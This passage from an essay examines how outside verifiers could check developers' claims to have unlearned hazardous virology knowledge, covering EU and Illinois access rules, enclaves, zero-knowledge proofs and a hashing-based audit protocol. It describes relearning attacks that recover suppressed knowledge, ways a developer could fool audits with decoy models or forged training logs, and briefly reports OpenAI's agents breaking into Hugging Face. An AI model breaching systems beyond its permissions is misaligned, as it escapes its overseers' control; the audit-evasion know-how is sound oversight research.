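| EU, Article 92 | Probably, for a model on the EU market | Arguable for unlearning, unlikely for filtering | Probably | Up to the Commission |
| EU code of practice | Not named, but gradients and activations are | Perhaps, as a version with few mitigations | Only if the developer agrees | Not settled for embedded evaluators |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, with redactions |
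| California and New York | No | No | No | Nothing to publish |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Possibly, through evaluators on site | Possibly | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |
| Voluntary agreements | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Depends on the agreement |

The answers for the EU and Illinois are interpretations of the legal texts, which no court or regulator has yet applied to a request for weights.

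The EU has the strongest right to test the model but doesn't have to tell anyone the result. Illinois requires a public report from an auditor who may never have run the model.

### Papers, research checkpoints and secret findings

These laws are all aimed at companies with very large models, so they don't cover most research on unlearning. By the estimate given earlier, GRAM's largest model took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, about 33,000 times below the Illinois threshold. Even a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also below it. The EU covers smaller models than Illinois does, but the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, which excludes GRAM. These laws are unlikely to affect a university group that applies unlearning to a downloadable model with seven billion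 weights.

This is partly reasonable, because a regulator with 40 safety staff should not spend their time on models trained on children's stories in two languages. But the models in the three Anthropic-linked papers are too small for the regulators, and machine-learning conferences don't insist on weights. The law also applies mostly to the companies with the best reasons for keeping weights from the public, although they only have to show the weights to officials.

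Checkpoints that a company never sells are another gap. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin reports that lawyers say this exemption puts model testing out of the AI Office's reach. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may show whether the lawyers are right.

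If they are, a company could publish a paper about an unlearned copy of its best model, never sell that copy, and not have to give the Commission access to it. The exemption could also cover an unfiltered baseline that the company trained only for comparison. It would be harder to use for the biology claim as I described it, because the developer made that claim about a commercial model. Illinois's law is stronger here on paper, because it applies to companies that train frontier models and requires their frameworks to cover risks from internal use, but an auditor would still be checking the framework.

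The most serious gap for readers may be that findings can stay secret. If a confidential test shows that unlearning failed and nobody reports it, the original claim stays in print and other developers may copy the method. The EU can fine a company for misleading the Commission in reply to a formal request, but Article 101 does not specifically penalise leaving a mistaken blog post online. Illinois's ban on misleading statements could help more, because a developer that repeated its claim after an auditor had shown it to be false could hardly say it was acting in good faith.

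### What developers object to

Leaks are the developers' best objection to mandatory access. Every additional copy of the weights is another one to steal, and officials are obvious targets for foreign spies. Suppose that each outside verifier holding a copy had a 1% chance of losing it in a given year. With ten verifiers, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

This is an argument against sending copies to regulators in several countries, but not against tests on the developer's own servers. Illinois explicitly allows companies to require that the work be done on their premises. The EU regulation allows internal access but doesn't specify where tests must take place, so the Commission could ask for a copy. A developer should be able to reply that on-site access is enough. If the Commission also wanted to switch off the logs, the two sides would need another way to detect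 copying.

Developers also worry that experts will take trade secrets to their rivals. The experts' duty of secrecy continues after the work ends, and medicines regulators already see confidential manufacturing processes under similar duties. But an expert who moves to a rival will still remember how the developer built its model. The EU regulation requires experts to stay independent during their appointment but doesn't bar them from joining another AI company right after it ends. A cooling-off period would be a simple improvement, and the AI Office has raised the idea as a possible topic for its January workshop.

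The complaint that auditors may be unqualified is also fair, though incompetence may hurt the public more than the company. An auditor who ran one weak retraining attack on the biology model and recovered nothing would give the developer an official-looking endorsement. TAR and RepNoise both passed their developers' own tests, and it took specialists to find the flaws. The AI Office's workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers the qualifications and independence that evaluators need. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. It also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but the field hasn't yet agreed on how to audit a model for knowledge it is supposed to have lost.

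While the EU was drafting its code, industry respondents argued that outside assessment should stay voluntary because the Act permits either internal or external testing. They preferred methods that need less access, such as independent research and bug bounties. These methods help find jailbreaks in a product, but they can't establish whether unlearning has removed the targeted biology knowledge from the model.

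## Showing weights to a verifier without publishing them

A verifier can test a model without keeping a copy of it, whether it has a legal right of access or the developer's invitation. Researchers call this structured access, in which the verifier works with the model under controls that the developer sets. The options range from sending a file under contract to proving a result mathematically. Options closer to mathematical proof require the developer to trust the verifier less, but they usually also limit what the verifier can do.

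### Downloads under agreement

The simplest option is to send the weights to selected researchers who promise not to pass them on. They can retrain the model, inspect it and invent new attacks as they go, and the developer pays for little more than a file transfer. But the developer has to trust every recipient's honesty and computer security. The LLaMA models that leaked in 2023 had been shared this way.

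Gated downloads therefore suit checkpoints that would do little harm if they leaked (such as treated copies of public models), but not Claude or Gemini.

### Retraining and internals through an interface

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer an interface that accepts training data and returns activations. A verifier could then run a relearning test remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, has let researchers experiment remotely on the internals of Llama 3.1 405B, so model size is not a major obstacle. However, Llama's weights are public. For closed frontier models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that access to internals is highly limited and that outside access generally depends on the developer's discretion. A company that screens customers' training data for hazardous biology would also have to make an exception for the verifier,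 because a relearning test needs that kind of text.

Charnock and colleagues think white-box access probably allows the most accurate risk assessments. They suggest it for models that are a large jump in capability over earlier ones, and for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

More access doesn't always help, though. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors, varying the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how many of a model's layers they could see. For detecting lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, seeing the layer nearest the output was crucial, and deeper layers added little. Extra queries and computing mattered more than access when the auditors measured whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. A company could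 sometimes offer more queries and computing instead of access to its model's internals.

Unlearning is probably not one of those cases, since extra queries can't reveal what retraining would bring back. A verifier limited to an interface also can't be sure which model is answering. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that sometimes reported a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching this, and the layers nearest the input helped most. They used small classifiers, so the result may not hold for language models.

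### Testing on the developer's premises

Evaluators who work inside the company can, in principle, do anything its own researchers can, on its largest models. The main drawback is the staff time this takes, and the company also has to trust a few visitors not to pass secrets to a rival.

In practice, the terms of access can be narrow. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed with the company beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

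Six days would be enough for a relearning test. By the estimate given earlier, the longest attack in Deep Ignorance would take about 500 chip-hours on a model with 400 billion weights, or eight hours on 64 chips. But the verifier would need permission to retrain the model, whereas those researchers couldn't even query it.

Developers and evaluators must also agree on what the evaluators can publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies worried about leaks of trade secrets. Negotiators were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators work,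 and whether to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. A relearning test should be easier to agree on than a broad investigation, because its main result is a few percentages that reveal almost nothing about how the company built the model.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose encrypted memory the machine's operator can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a measurement of the software inside when the enclave starts, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's key.

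*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to reveal its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal its test, in case the developer trains the model to pass. Both encrypt their material and send it to the enclave. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall score, and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the weights, the test code and the test data. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one weight changes it. The auditor therefore learns the score and the hash of the weights that produced it, but nothing else about the weights.

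The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, on Amazon's servers. It produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. On an ordinary graphics processor, the unrounded model produced 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. Most of the difference arose because these enclaves used general-purpose processors.

Schnabl and colleagues think secure graphics processors could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Nvidia's Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A frontier model needs this because it doesn't fit on one chip.

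Both sides still have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers keep finding ways to attack enclaves. Whoever physically has the machine is best placed to attack it, so a developer might fake the results or a verifier might steal the weights. A data centre that neither side controls would be a reasonable compromise. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the two sides could repeat the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, but then a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the weights.

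### Cryptographic proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and later proves that a model with those weights gave a particular answer to a particular question. The verifier can check the proof without relying on a trusted chip, and learns nothing more about the weights.

Until recently, inference proofs were practical only for fairly small models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses 16 billion of its about 401 billion weights for each token. Pogorelec reports a 70- to 95-fold overhead in *Anthropic open-sources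 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

That sounds prohibitive but isn't for a multiple-choice exam. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve handles text in windows of 1,024 tokens, at about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip, and by default each proof checks one token of output. One token is enough to answer A, B, C or D. For the 1,270 or so biology questions in WMDP, with one window per question, the time is

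1,270 × 1,024 / 111 ≈ 11,700 seconds

or a little over three hours. At the rental price used earlier, that costs about $9.

Hiding the weights is essential for a closed model. Solberg's own system proves a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents, but each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. A verifier who requested one proof per question would have them all after fifteen exams. Solberg therefore recommends the system for auditing open models.

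Designs that need less computation have other weaknesses. The lightweight method commits to a run of Llama 2 7B in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proofs disclose some of the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the computation, but with its default settings a company could skip just under half of the work and still pass. That is tolerable for catching a company that serves a cheaper model than it advertises, but much too loose for certifying an exam score.

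Most of these systems also prove the behaviour of a modified version of the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic instead of the model's ordinary arithmetic. In two samples of text, FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the original 6.8% and 9.4% of the time. The difference could matter especially for unlearning, because rounding weights to 4 bits has sometimes brought back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. A verifier should test the version that the developer sells.

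*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a cryptographic audit. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't prepare the model for it. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main components of the calculation, measured separately, not a complete proof.

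These methods don't extend to a relearning test, because proving that someone retrained a model correctly is far harder than proving what the model answered. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image classifier. At that rate, proving a 10,000-step attack on the classifier would take about 104 days. For now, a verifier who wants to retrain a closed model needs a fine-tuning interface, a visit to the developer or secure hardware.

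| Means | What the verifier learns | Whom or what the developer must trust | Main cost to the developer | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download under agreement | Anything it can think of testing | Every recipient | Risk of a leak | 65 billion weights (LLaMA) |
| Interface for retraining and internals | Results of the operations it allows | Its own access controls | Computing and support | 405 billion (internals of an open model) |
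| Work on the premises | Whatever the terms allow | A few visitors | Staff time | Frontier models of undisclosed size |
| Secure hardware | A score tied to particular weights | The chip's manufacturer | Setup, and perhaps 5 times the computing on secure graphics processors | 8 billion |
| Cryptographic proof | Proven answers from particular weights | The mathematics and the software | 70 to 95 times the computing | 401 billion |

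### A protocol for an unlearning claim

Suppose a company says it has removed virology from its commercial model. Secure hardware could let a verifier test the claim as follows.

1. The company publishes two hashes along with its claim, H(θ_T) for the treated weights and H(θ_B) for the matched baseline.
2. The verifier writes a hidden test made up of unrelated virology facts, and publishes a hash of the test and of the training settings it will use. It also announces a fixed budget, say 10,000 steps of retraining, repeated five times with the examples in different random orders.
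3. The company sends both sets of weights to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave computes their hashes and stops unless they match the published ones.
4. The verifier sends its encrypted test, and the enclave checks that hash too. It examines both models, retrains a copy of each on four fifths of the facts, examines the copies on the remaining fifth, and deletes everything.
5. The enclave signs the scores together with all the hashes. Both sides have agreed in advance to publish the scores, whatever they are.

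The hash check in step 3 stops the company from substituting another model on the day of the test. It works only because the company published its hashes before the verifier revealed anything. Otherwise, the company could tailor a model to the test and publish that model's hash. The verifier's hash protects the company by keeping the verifier from trying one test after another until the model fails.

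Suppose that on the held-out facts the treated model scores 27% before retraining and 58% after, while the baseline scores 66% and 67%. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is then

58 / 67 ≈ 0.87

so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. If the treated model had reached only 28%, the rate would be 0.42, close to the 0.37 that blind guessing would give.

A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show that the file is the model customers use. The company could commit to a decoy from the start, such as a model that never learned much virology. Schnabl and colleagues address this by also serving customers from an enclave that runs only weights that passed the audit. FlashProve could help similarly, since it ties each answer to a committed model. Without either method, the verifier can at least compare the treated model's answers with those from the company's public service.

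The baseline could be a decoy too. A company could secretly give it extra virology training, which would make the treated model's recovery look smaller by comparison. The enclave can check for this by running the company's unlearning code on the baseline and confirming that the result matches the treated weights, apart from tiny rounding differences. Unlearning is usually quick, so the check takes little compute. The same check isn't feasible for filtering, because the enclave would have to repeat the entire training run.

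A harder problem is that the verifier has to choose the attack before seeing the model. Real attackers can study why an attempt failed and try again, but in this protocol the verifier sees only final scores and has to guess. A company that knows the usual attacks can also prepare for them. In the rescaling experiment described earlier, researchers changed how fast a model relearned a subject without adding or removing any knowledge. Keeping the training settings secret until the company has committed to its weights helps against this. Allowing the verifier several rounds, with some information about the model's internals after each, would also help, but those extra reports from the enclave could reveal things the company wants to protect.

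### What final weights can't show

The protocol tests what a model can do, but it is much less useful for finding out what data the developer trained it on. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* why even full access to the weights can't establish what that data was.

A model learns in small steps. At each one, the developer takes a batch of b examples and changes the weights w by an average over the batch:

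w_(t+1) = w_t − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇L(w_t, x_i)

∇L(w_t, x_i) is the gradient for example x_i, the direction of weight change that would most increase the error on that example, and η sets the step size. Only the batch's average gradient affects the weights, and different batches can have almost the same average.

Suppose a hospital patient asks a developer to remove her record, and a verifier demands a training log as evidence. The log lists the batch of examples used at each step and the weights before and after. The verifier repeats the steps and accepts small discrepancies, because different computers round numbers slightly differently. A dishonest developer can replace each logged batch that contained the record with one that doesn't but changes the weights in nearly the same way. The log then passes the check, and the developer appears never to have used the record, even though the model's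 weights are unchanged.

Thudi and colleagues demonstrated such forgeries on standard models and datasets. They compare the method to building a Lego castle from borrowed blocks. If two friends lent you identical blocks and one wants his back, you could give him the other friend's spare and leave the castle unchanged. They conclude that a developer can't use its final weights to prove unlearning, and can only show, under outside scrutiny, that it followed a particular procedure. Secure hardware could provide that scrutiny by recording each batch during training, but the developer would have to plan for this before training began.

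The result doesn't undermine the biology claim, which is about capability. If no realistic amount of retraining gets useful virology out of a model, it hardly matters for public safety whether the model was once trained on a virology paper. Proof that it wasn't would offer little reassurance, since it might have learned the same facts from a textbook. For the patient, what the model was trained on does matter, because she may have a right to have her record removed even if the model can't reproduce any of it.

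Claims about filtering often combine a claim about the model's history ("We removed these documents before training") with a claim about its capability ("the model can't help anyone make a virus"). A relearning test mainly provides evidence about capability.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on comparison with a retrained model are generally not auditable. It proposes a statistical test of whether the model's outputs still depend on the information the developer meant to remove. This gives a verifier something to measure, but the test could miss knowledge that appears in the outputs only after someone trains the model further.

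### A few approved testers or many strangers

Compared with publishing the weights, all the confidential arrangements reduce the number of people who can look for flaws. Suppose that any one outside researcher has a 5% chance of finding a serious weakness in a defence. If sixty of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Three approved testers with the same skill would have a 14% chance of finding the weakness. They will probably be more skilled than average and have better access, but even if each had a 30% chance, together they would find it only 66% of the time. The real gap may be larger, because approved testers tend to know one another and use similar methods, or smaller, because sixty strangers rarely test the same checkpoint.

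Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, which worries some of the experts Reuters cites. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), Curi reports that critics have criticized some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement. Whether or not that complaint is fair, a tester's result is unlikely to convince people who distrust the tester. With public weights, people don't have to agree on whom to trust, because doubters can repeat the attack on the model themselves.

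Approved testers can also only try the attacks known at the time. If they run a relearning test in 2026, someone may find a better attack the following year. Testers would then need another invitation to try it on the withheld weights, whereas anyone could try it on a published checkpoint. The published hash helps a little, since it lets a later verifier confirm that the company has provided the same weights and not an improved version.

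Secure hardware could recover some of what is lost by letting people whom a company would never invite to its offices test its claim. The company could leave its committed checkpoint in an enclave and let many researchers submit attacks to run there, with each receiving only a score. By the earlier estimate, even a long attack on a very large model would cost about $1,400 in computing, or $7,000 if the enclave made it five times as expensive. The company, a funder or the researcher could pay. Someone would have to check that the submitted code couldn't leak the weights, and the work would be slow because researchers couldn't see the model.
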